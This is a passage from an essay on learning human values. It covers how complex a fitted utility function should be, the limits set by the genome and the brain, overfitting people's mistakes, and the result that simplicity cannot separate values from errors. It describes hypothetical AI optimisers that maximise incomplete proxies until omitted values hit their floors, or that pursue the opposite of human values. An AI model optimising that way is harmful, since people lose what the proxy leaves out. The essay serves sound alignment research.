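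The penalty's choice is more sensitive to the amount of data. With the same success rates but only 100 choices, the money function needs 98 bits in total and the three-value function needs 101, so the penalty selects the money function. With 50 choices, it selects coin tossing over both, although the person's values haven't changed. A penalty allows as much detail as the evidence can support, so the fitted function can become more complex as the record grows, whereas a fixed limit stays where the builder set it.

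The result can also depend on the language used to describe the functions. If the three-value function took 65 bits because the language had no short words for friendship and rest, the money function would be selected even with 200 choices.

Numbers inside a function also take bits to write down, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the precision chosen for them affects the trade-off. With β = 1, the best-fitting value of the lake for the commuter is 5 minutes and 23 seconds. Specifying a value from 0 to 15 minutes takes 4 bits to the nearest minute and about 10 bits to the nearest second. Rounding to 5 minutes therefore saves about 6 bits and adds only about 2 bits to the description of her hundred mornings, so the total is shorter without the seconds.

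Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a result that supports using a fixed complexity limit. Their models are finite sets of possible records. At every level of complexity, the model that gives the shortest description of the data is also the best explanation at that level, in the sense that the data look typical of it, up to small error terms. This holds even if the true source of the data isn't among the candidates, which is useful for value learning because people may have no exact utility function to find. But the theorem doesn't determine which level to use.

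Kolmogorov, who proposed this approach in 1974, hinted at how to choose the complexity limit. The curve of bits left unexplained against bits allowed for the model drops steeply at first and then, if what remains is pure noise, falls by one bit for every bit added. In the example, the first 10 bits save 24, the next 30 save 54, and the next 160 save only 122. The bend at 40 bits marks where the regularities in this record run out. It suggests a limit without anyone having to measure human values, but the limit proposed is one that matches those values.

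### Do human values have a short description?

Yudkowsky argues that human values don't all reduce to a single value such as happiness. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. People often pursue freedom because it makes them happy, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would drop freedom as soon as it found a more effective way to produce happiness, such as building many brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

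Each item may also take many facts to specify. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and when corrected again, a human in a simulated world. The person then has to explain that relationships should be real and what makes a relationship good, and none of these corrections follows from the earlier ones.

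He contrasts this with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core: prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move. He doesn't expect values to carry over to new problems in this way, so an AI that does well on several moral problems may still fail on a new one that is unlike them.

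Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values into a neat principle to fail. His reason is that there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so almost no string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings chosen at random. A table of planetary positions looks as irregular as a random string, yet most of it follows from the law of gravity. Failed reductions, such as Bentham's attempt to derive all human value from pleasure, are better evidence that human values are complex.

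None of this provides a value for *k*. The 1,000 bytes are an illustration, and Yudkowsky's closest thing to an estimate is his claim that Frankena's list wouldn't fit into one page of code, which is only a lower bound. A commenter under his page doubted that the exact complexity matters, arguing that nobody is ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of what people want, and that this would be true even if everyone wanted only diamonds. That may be right for most decisions about AI, but a builder still has to choose *k*, and a limit suited to values that take a thousand bits to specify would exclude values that take a billion.

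The Kolmogorov complexity of human values could be small, because the definition ignores running time. Yudkowsky considers a program with perhaps 100 states that reruns evolutionary histories until a species similar to humanity appears, and then uses that species to identify value. He sets it aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. So the complexity limit has to apply to functions that a real computer can evaluate, which may be much longer than the shortest program.

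Another doubt is about what counts as a value, since some of the detail in behaviour clearly doesn't. A commenter in the discussion *What's wrong with simplicity of value* gives the examples of involuntary swearing in some people with Tourette syndrome and the ease with which some people become addicted to gambling. One question in the discussion is how much would be left if people kept only the values they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has revised her judgments and principles until they agree with one another. One participant gets bored like everyone else but saw no clear reason to turn boredom into a preference about the future. If many apparent values are like this, the values that survive reflection could be much simpler than the behaviour.

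Defenders of the thesis replied that only a few of all possible values are simple, and that our untidy brains are unlikely to contain one of them. The sceptic asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare, when much of mathematics is simple. A more concrete reply was that even theories that look simple become more complex when someone tries to make them precise. A utilitarian who wanted to program her theory into an AI would need formal criteria for identifying pleasures and pains in the physical world, and a way to compare infinitely large worlds. One participant said that many utilitarians had worked for sixty years without producing a theory that precise. The sceptic answered that utilitarians had had little reason to look for one until recently.

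If reflection would discard most of what people now act on, a complexity limit matched to their present behaviour is too loose. Several participants also doubted that reflection leads everyone to the same values, since people start with different intuitions and may come to disagree more. In that case, human values have no single complexity for the limit to match.

### What the genome can hold

Inborn drives, such as hunger or a baby's interest in faces, come from the genome, so they can't contain more information than it does. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, roughly what an old compact disc holds (*Lost in translation*). In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), Zador calculates that listing every connection in a human brain would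 take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as many. The genome therefore can't list the connections and instead encodes rules for growing them.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much such rules can compress a network. They trained one network, with about 600,000 connection strengths, to read handwritten digits, and a second, with about 2,000 parameters, to generate those strengths. The generated network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any further training, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained one. A short description can therefore produce behaviour that seems to need a long one, so the size of a brain is a poor guide to the complexity of its drives.

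Researchers can lower the limit set by the genome by leaving out DNA that natural selection doesn't preserve. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimate that selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the genome, or about 490 million bits. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* cites about 13 per cent as being under some degree of constraint, or nearly 800 million bits, with 3.5 per cent showing the strongest signs of it.

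A much-discussed lower figure, 25 megabytes (200 million bits), is unreliable. Yudkowsky calculated it in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* as the upper limit on a human's meaningful DNA. He assumed that selection supplies about one bit per generation and has to repair copying errors at a rate of one in 100 million bases. He then added a note that his own simulation had failed to confirm the result, and advised readers not to cite it. Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* also derives a limit on the information that selection can put into a genome, which depends on the mutation rate and on whether reproduction is sexual.

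One objection is that DNA is more like the seed of a computer-generated landscape than a full description, because the process that interprets it adds complexity of its own. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that such a process can't create useful design from nothing. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, someone would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produced it. The objection still shows that the genome's limit on complexity holds only relative to a language, here chemistry and the machinery of the cell. An AI with a good model of biology could use that language without having to encode it in the fitted function.

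The genome gives an upper limit of roughly half a billion bits, though most of those bits presumably specify things like livers and bones. This limit is also very loose for a function fitted to one person. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. If she made a two-way choice every four seconds, a lookup table of all her choices would take about 420 million bits, which is below the limit. The limit would exclude lookup tables only if the program pooled the records of many people, which makes sense for drives that people share.

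### What experience adds

A woman's genes contain nothing about her sister or the town where she grew up. Zador describes how inborn and learned abilities work together. Inborn circuits may prepare a baby to recognise faces, for example, but she learns particular faces during her life. If values develop in the same way, the genome may make a person ready to become attached to people, while experience determines whom she loves and culture determines what she thinks she owes them. Most of the information in an adult's values could then come from outside the genome.

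If we ignore chance events in the brain's development, the genome limits K(values | experience), the complexity of a person's values given her experience, rather than K(values). The genome's limit could apply to an AI that fitted the rule by which people acquire values and then ran that rule on a particular life. This would require a detailed record of what the person saw, heard and chose. An AI that fits the adult's values directly needs a function complex enough to include whatever she has learned to care about.

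The only available ceiling is the brain's storage capacity. *Lost in translation* reports a common estimate of about 10¹⁴ bits, or one bit per synapse, and considers this too low. Even this is about 60,000 times the length of a lookup table of the choices of a woman who makes a two-way choice every waking second of her life, so as a complexity limit it would exclude nothing. To get a useful limit, someone would have to measure how much of what a brain stores is values rather than facts and skills, and the friendship example suggests that these may not separate cleanly.

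### What people can comprehend

Q Home (2025) argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that people by default care only about things they could, in principle, easily comprehend or influence. People can't form preferences about things they can't consider. If so, the limits of human understanding also limit the complexity of human values, including the learned ones.

In the comments, TsviBT objected that a friend is someone "who can always surprise you", and that this is part of the point of friendship. Q Home replied with the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random. A person can't follow the program's successive states, but she can easily understand wanting nobody to alter it. Similarly, someone who cares about a friend cares about properties of him that she can understand. This helps keep the utility function's description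 short, because the function can refer to the friend without describing his mind.

Davidmanheim, another commenter, pointed out that people have pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. They taste something and judge it, using machinery they can't inspect. Q Home answered that this machinery can count as part of a person's ability to comprehend. This broad definition makes the principle hard to dispute, but it raises the limit towards the capacity of the brain. Defining comprehension as conscious understanding might give a low limit, but the food example counts against that version of the principle.

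Neither reading gives a figure in bits. Q Home meant the principle to help an AI avoid disturbing human values without having to learn them in detail, not to supply such a figure. The principle could still help a builder design the language used to describe utility functions. If that language reserves short descriptions for concepts that people find easy to grasp, functions built from those concepts will count as less complex than functions about arrangements of atoms that nobody could notice.

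A builder who can't estimate the complexity of values can still choose *k* by experiment. The program fits functions to part of the record under several limits, and the builder keeps the limit whose function best predicts the rest. The lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for the choices held back. The three-value function passes if it still predicts about 85 per cent of them. But a function also scores better for capturing anything that makes behaviour predictable, including a habit that the person would gladly lose.

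## What goes wrong when the fitted function is too simple or too complex?

If the function is too simple, it underfits: it leaves out real values, and their effects on behaviour are counted as noise. A function that is too complex overfits by including mistakes, habits or accidents as if they were values. The same function can have both faults, because the program includes whatever best helps it predict choices, and a habit may do that better than a value.

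### Values that rarely decide a choice

Suppose the woman who made the 200 choices in the last example cares about her sister's health as well as about money, friendship and rest. Her sister's health was at stake in only two of the choices, and both times she gave up money and rest to protect it. If a term for her sister's health adds 15 bits to the function and raises its success rate from 85 to 86 per cent, it shortens the description of the choices by only about 5 bits. Because of the complexity penalty, the fitted function therefore omits the term, and the two choices count as errors. At these rates, the record would need nearly 590 choices before the term saved as many bits as it added.

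A person may hold a value strongly even though it rarely shows up in the record of her choices, perhaps because nothing has threatened what she values. Hardly anyone makes a choice based on whether the air will stay breathable, because none of an ordinary person's options would change that. A powerful AI might have options that would. The fit weights a value by how often it changes what the person chooses, but the harm from leaving it out depends on how much she could lose.

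### Maximising a function with something missing

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine that maximises a function covering only some of what a person cares about. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, and the person's true utility rises with each of them. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, and each has a minimum value. The machine receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that function for as long as it can. A complexity limit with room for only some of a person's values would produce this kind of proxy.

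Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, with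 all four attributes at 5. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, but anyone who watched only the early stages would have thought the proxy was a good one.

The second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually push true utility to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when a condition called compactness does. Roughly, compactness means that the world can't change without limit in any direction while staying within the available resources and above a given level of utility. It holds, for example, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount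 of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, also released the referees' reports. One referee thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility strictly increases with every attribute. That assumption doesn't always hold, because people want many things, such as warmth or salt, only in moderation. The same referee restated the second theorem so that it sounded almost circular: moving arbitrarily far does unlimited damage unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited damage. Another referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences at all.

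That last objection doesn't affect the first theorem, because its proof uses only the proxy and the cost of resources. The theorem does require the omitted values to compete for resources with the included ones. If the sister's health uses nothing that the AI could spend on money, friendship or rest, the AI has no reason to reduce it. But health takes money and time, and it is hard to think of many values that a sufficiently ambitious plan would not affect.

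### When an omission does harm

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but rejects compactness as an account of when proxies fail, arguing in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness does not guarantee that true utility falls. Take two goods, *x* and *y*, with true utility *x* + *y*, a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and a floor of zero for each good. These constraints satisfy compactness. A machine that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both goods started at 3, utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, because *y* reached its floor before the losses outgrew the gains. The second theorem guarantees disaster only if the floors are low, and they may not be.

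Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those functions too. If we map *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states, compactness no longer holds, but the machine still goes to the same corner as before and the outcome is just as far from the best one.

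Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in any state that is best by the true function, so maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the machine had done nothing. Actual Balance only requires ranking states from worse to better, so it applies even if nobody can say how much better one state is than another.

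We can therefore test a fitted function by asking, for each value it might have dropped, whether any amount of the included goods would make up for losing that value entirely. The answer is probably no for the woman's sister, but it is yes for a slight preference for blue mugs, so the function can omit that preference. Neth also defines two measures of loss. The ideal loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy produces, and the actual loss uses today's state instead of the best one. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4, while the actual loss is 1.75 from the better starting point and −0.25 from the worse one. Finding and maximising the true function is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss.

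He therefore corrects the argument against incomplete functions more than he refutes it, and he still concludes that maximising a fixed proxy is often bad in the long run. But the model gives no timescale, and an AI that optimises an incomplete function only weakly may do good for a long time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the machine holds every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. A NeurIPS referee objected that if a growing tree's height isn't in the proxy, the machine has to keep cutting the tree back. In the second, the function stays short, but at regular intervals the person selects the J attributes that matter most at the margin, and the machine works on those until the next change. True utility rises if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between changes.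 But as the same referee objected, selecting those attributes requires the true utility function, and anyone who had that could give it to the machine.

These results often come with a stronger claim, that extreme optimisation of even a slightly wrong utility function produces a worthless outcome. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the case for it in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two functions may agree across ordinary situations, but a powerful optimiser searches far beyond them. If the functions diverge there, the state that scores highest on the wrong one will score about as well on the right one as a state picked at random. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the functions diverge. The usual examples also involve quite specific omissions, such as a future without boredom or without consciousness. People's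 values differ too, and if every small difference were fatal, most people would be as dangerous to each other as a misaligned machine, given the same power. So an error's size in bits is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The three items in the woman's function could all be slightly off without mattering much, while the missing 15 bits for her sister could be a disaster.

### The right ingredients in too simple a form

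A function can include everything a person values and still be too simple. Food has to be both safe and tasty, but a function that adds points for safety to points for taste will give a slightly poisonous dish a high score if it tastes good enough.

Kitch and Nihar Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this problem for people who score something on several criteria and then give an overall score, such as hotel guests or reviewers of scientific papers. They assumed only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Some preferences that meet this assumption are so far from a weighted sum that the best-fitting weighted sum does as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. That remains true if the model gives each criterion its own curve and lets criteria interact in the usual ways. With unevenly sampled data, a fitted weighted sum can even give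 more weight to the less important of two criteria.

These are worst cases. On real hotel ratings, the more flexible method cut the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69 per cent compared with a weighted sum, but this improvement was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. A builder who compared the models only on how well they predicted ratings could easily miss that one had the wrong form. The difference would matter more if an AI maximised the function, because the AI would look for combinations of scores that few guests had rated.

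### Lottery tickets and seatbelts

Overfitting is easiest to see when the program assumes that people never make mistakes. It must then infer that a man who buys lottery tickets values the tickets, and that a man who drives without a seatbelt values driving without one. An AI that maximised the resulting function would preserve both practices into the far future. It would also conclude that most people don't much mind human extinction, because they do little to prevent it.

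Allowing for random slips removes some of these errors, but people repeat other mistakes every week. Suppose that in ten of the thirty choices that the three-value function gets wrong, the woman bought a lottery ticket displayed beside the supermarket till, although she would rather have kept the money. A fourth candidate function adds a liking for lottery tickets at the checkout to the three values, which makes it 15 bits longer, and predicts 90 per cent of the choices.

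| Function | Success rate | Bits for the function | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, friendship and rest | 85% | 40 | 122 | 162 |
| The same, plus her sister's health | 86% | 55 | 117 | 172 |
| The same three, plus checkout tickets | 90% | 55 | 94 | 149 |
| All five | 91% | 70 | 87 | 157 |

The function with the tickets has the lowest total, so the program counts a regular mistake as one of her values. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because no weight selects only the three real values. If each bit of the function counts for less than about 1.83 bits of unexplained choice, the tickets stay in. Above that, the program chooses the function that values only money, which leaves out friendship and rest as well as the tickets.

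Even a perfectly chosen fixed limit does no better. Her actual values, including her sister's health, take 55 bits to describe. A builder who knew this and set the limit at 55 would still get the function that includes the lottery tickets, because it is the best fit of that length. The limit caps the program's length, and fitting fills that length with whatever predicts the most choices. Raising the limit to 70 adds her sister's health to the function but does not remove the lottery tickets.

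Perhaps buying the tickets isn't a mistake. Some people enjoy having a cheap ticket to daydream about from Monday until the Saturday draw, and if the woman is one of them, the extra 15 bits describe something she values. Her 200 choices would look the same whether or not the tickets were a mistake.

Including a false value is often less harmful than leaving out a real one. Suppose a person has two equally important values, and the squares of the amounts provided can't add up to more than 100. The best result is about 7.1 of each, or 14.1 in total. If the function includes a third, false value with the same weight, the AI provides 5.8 of each, and the real values total 11.5. If the function omits one of the real values, the AI provides 10 of the other and none of the omitted one. This seems to favour a generous complexity limit, provided the false value takes only a limited share of the resources.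 If each ticket keeps adding the same number of points while friendship and rest add less and less, an AI with a large budget will spend most of it on tickets. Some false values also oppose real ones directly. For example, a function that rewards driving without a seatbelt works against the man's wish to stay alive.

### Why the usual cures don't transfer

In statistics, overfitting usually means fitting noise, which by definition doesn't recur. The standard remedies rely on this. For example, testing a function on choices held back from the fit exposes accidental features such as the bonus for taking the motorway on twenty particular dates.

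The woman's ticket habit recurs, so if she makes another 200 choices, the function that includes the tickets will predict about 90 per cent of them, while the function with only her three real values will predict about 85 per cent. Testing the functions on new choices therefore favours the wrong one, and a larger test would favour it more strongly.

Early stopping ends a neural network's training when its error on held-out data begins to rise. Learning the habit lowers that error, so training continues until the network has learned it. Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity, like the one in the table, and penalises each detail according to how much complexity it adds. The tickets and the sister's health add the same amount, so they receive the same penalty. A different penalty might be larger for mistakes than for values, but its designer would need to know which details were mistakes.

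All three methods test how well a model predicts behaviour, so the best possible score goes to a model that predicts every choice, including each time she would buy a ticket at the checkout. Some researchers want such a model. Binz and colleagues, in *Centaur*, trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, in order to predict and simulate human behaviour. A simulation of people should reproduce their mistakes, but a utility function for an AI shouldn't treat those mistakes as goals.

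Kitch and Shah use regularisation and cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test on different parts of the data. These methods suit their main purpose, which is to learn how reviewers turn criteria into scores. But they also use the fitted function to correct individual reviewers, and estimate that nearly 16 per cent of one conference's decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the criteria in the community's shared way. This correction treats a departure from the shared function as a bias. A prejudice common to all the reviewers would be part of that function, and the held-out reviews would support it.

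### Flexibility and prediction in real choices

Psychologists have measured how much accuracy a more flexible model of choice can gain. The largest such study, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), uses choices between two gambles with given payoffs and probabilities. Its dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems by online participants, who earned 75 cents plus a tenth of their winnings from one randomly selected problem.

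In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 9,831 problems of this kind, starting with strict assumptions and relaxing them one at a time. The most constrained networks learned a utility for each payoff and weighted it by its true probability, as expected utility theory prescribes. The next could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people choose. The least constrained could use any information about both gambles in any way. The table gives the share of problems on which each model predicted the gamble that most participants favoured.

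| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Learned utilities, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Learned utilities, distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
| A mixture of simple theories that depends on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Peterson and colleagues tested every model on problems that weren't used to fit it, so fitting noise can't explain the gains. The most flexible model did best because the apparent value of a gamble depended on the gamble it was paired with. A utility function that gives each gamble one number, regardless of the alternative, can't represent this.

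Some of the extra accuracy clearly comes from describing mistakes. The simpler theories did especially badly on problems where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Participants sometimes chose the worse gamble anyway, and the mixture model handles this with a fixed probability learned from the data. Including that probability makes the model describe behaviour more accurately, but presumably nobody wanted less money. The same problem arose in the checkout ticket example, but here it appears in real data, and modelling the mistake improves accuracy on a held-out test.

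*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) measured the trade-off between complexity and fit more directly, by searching for formulas that predict the choices in the same dataset. On its complexity scale, a formula that scores 2 predicts no better than a coin toss. Expected utility theory scores 14 and prospect theory 30. The best formula, which also emphasizes the advantages each gamble has over the other, scores 38. So more than half of prospect theory's complexity comes from features that expected utility theory lacks. One of these, giving small probabilities too much weight, is a standard explanation of why people buy lottery tickets. A complexity limit of 14 would exclude these features, but a builder would choose that limit only if he already believed they were mistakes.

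A model can also pass a held-out test by learning patterns specific to how the data were collected. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k, which was collected online, with an older set of 150 problems from laboratory experiments. Networks trained on either set predicted choices well on new problems from the same set but badly on problems from the other. A network trained on the laboratory data had an average squared error about five times as large on the online test problems as on the laboratory ones.

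The online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some were guessing. Starting with the network trained on laboratory data, they assumed that some online participants chose at random and added noise to the others' choices. This accounted for more than half of the discrepancy. A program that treated the online choices as careful would infer that people hardly mind which gamble they get. Ten times as many choices from the same website would reduce the program's uncertainty without correcting the error. Comparing data from different settings is a better test than holding back part of one dataset, though it can't reveal a mistake that people make in every setting.

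Later work suggests that the results aren't limited to gambles. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained networks on choices in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted the choices more accurately than existing theories did, again because people's reasoning depended on the context.

Other kinds of evidence may make some of this complexity unnecessary. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to classify the reasons people gave for choosing a gamble. The choices implied by these reasons matched the actual choices 95 per cent of the time. The reasons varied more with the structure of the problem than from person to person, and they explained the decisions more simply than reasons inferred from choices alone. A builder might therefore be able to fit a shorter function to a record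 that includes explanations. But a stated reason can explain a mistake as well as a good choice, as when someone says they bought a lottery ticket because they felt lucky.

### Kosoy's case for a balance

Kosoy hoped that a correct mathematical account of agents would balance underfitting and overfitting well. In her model, people's mistakes come from their limited computing power and from their initial guesses about questions they haven't yet thought through. The program fits these guesses and the utility function jointly.

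In Kosoy's toy example, a patient can take either a conventional or a homeopathic pill. She is initially 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works better, then sees a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. Without time to think, she doesn't connect the trial with her decision and takes the homeopathic pill. With time to think, she works out that the trial is a good guide to what cures people, and takes the conventional one. She may be in a hurry so often that nearly all her recorded choices are homeopathic. A utility function that rewards the pill that works, together with her initial belief, explains both kinds of choice, whereas one that rewards homeopathic pills can't explain why she switches when she has time. Kosoy's method would therefore infer that she prefers the conventional pill, even though she hardly ever takes it.

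The same reasoning could remove the lottery tickets from the woman's function if she stopped buying them whenever she had worked out the odds. This requires a record that shows what she does after thinking, or at least lets the program predict it. It also lets the program adjust her beliefs as well as her values to match her choices, and Kosoy acknowledged that this extra freedom could itself lead to overfitting.

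She replied that human values seem a natural description of humans, even to an outside observer who never watches anyone deliberate for very long. If so, a formal method that looks for natural descriptions should find roughly those values, without leaving out or adding too much. She said she had no impeccable argument for this. People read one another's goals easily, but they share a brain design and a lifetime of practice with the people they interpret. Her hope depends on whether a formal measure of naturalness would rank explanations as a human observer would.

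## Can a preference for simple explanations separate values from mistakes?

The woman's lottery tickets ended up in her utility function because the error model could describe only random slips. If the builder lets the error model describe habits too, the program can put the rule that she buys a ticket whenever she sees one at the till in the utility function as a liking or in the error model as a weakness. The rule takes 15 bits to write either way. Both versions predict the same choices and take 149 bits in total, so a preference for shorter explanations doesn't favour either one.

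Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits any reward function if the error model is free to vary. They also argued that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't separate values from mistakes.

### Every reward function fits

As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the AI already knows the person's whole policy π, so watching her for longer can't teach it anything. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person as a pair of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which contains all her skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the policy if

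p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. The commuter's hundred mornings are therefore compatible with loving lakes, hating lakes or liking roadworks.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. An AI that assumes the wrong planner may therefore still find a reward function that fits π perfectly, and the fit won't reveal the error.

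Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour may not determine a unique reward function. First, adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all changes neither the person's choices nor her preferences. Second, her behaviour in one environment may not reveal what she wants in another, though an observer could settle that by watching her in enough environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward function remains however many environments the observer tries.

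It also undermines the use of likelihood. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Nobody can calculate it without first deciding how probable each planner is, and the policy doesn't supply those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

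Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, illustrates the problem with a simple agent that presses button A over and over. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to button B, and another press of X switches it back. One reading is that the agent wants A pressed and that X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Another is that it always wanted B and that X frees it from some constraint, such as an annoying social obligation. A third is that X changes which button gives it pleasure. We know the agent's whole program, and it is consistent with all three readings. People can change each other's behaviour in similar ways, through manipulation, drugs or injury.

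The cost of choosing the wrong reward function can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy that the AI follows, both judged by the true reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, suppose an AI must choose between two options, each worth anything from −1 to 1. If it takes the first, that option might be worth −1 and the other 1, for a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule can guarantee less. An AI that knows a person's policy but nothing about her planner is in this position. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and doesn't show that it is likely.

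### Simple explanations that nobody wants

Results of this kind, called no free lunch theorems, usually stop mattering once we prefer simple hypotheses. For example, any number could come after 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the simplest rule gives 10. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem here. They construct three pairs that are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, but useless as accounts of what anyone wants.

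One pair combines a reward of zero for everything with the indifferent planner, which outputs π for any reward function. An AI given this zero reward would have no reason to do anything in particular.

Another explanation combines the greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 point for an action if the person would take it in that situation, and 0 otherwise. An AI that maximised this reward would copy the person, including her mistakes.

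The last pair reverses both parts. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π. An AI that maximised −R_π would do anything except what the person would do.

To see why these pairs are simple, start from any compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. For the greedy pair, the added program only has to run π on the current situation, compare the answer with the action and return 1 if they match. If (*p*, *R*) is the simplest compatible pair, then

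K(greedy pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where *c* is the length of those few lines, and the same holds for the other two. The pair that correctly describes the person can therefore be simpler than these by at most *c* bits. Someone could escape by inventing a programming language in which the correct pair has the description "0" and all others are enormously long, but to design that language she would need to know the correct pair already.

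Negating both the planner and the values in the correct pair also gives a pair that fits the behaviour. For any planner *p*, let −p be the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −R. Then −p, when given −R, produces p(R), which is π. So a person's behaviour always fits the exact opposite of her values too, if we assume she is as bad at pursuing those as she is good at pursuing her real ones. For example, the commuter's behaviour also fits the hypothesis that she hates the lake and keeps failing to avoid it.

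The mirror image needs two extra minus signs, so in most languages it is a few bits longer, and a strict preference for simplicity would reject it. But in a language that records penalties instead of rewards, the mirror image could be shorter. A margin of a few bits that depends on notation is poor protection against an AI that pursues the opposite of what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also tried two complexity measures that count running time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. The indifferent planner remained among the simplest, and so did the greedy pair, provided that the planner can read the code of the reward function. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every penalty used in machine learning, though he took it as a sign that those penalties would fail too.

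### Is the correct explanation more complex than the useless ones?

On the argument so far, simplicity fails to choose between the correct pair and the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about who is being irrational, is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. If so, a preference for simplicity would select a wrong pair.

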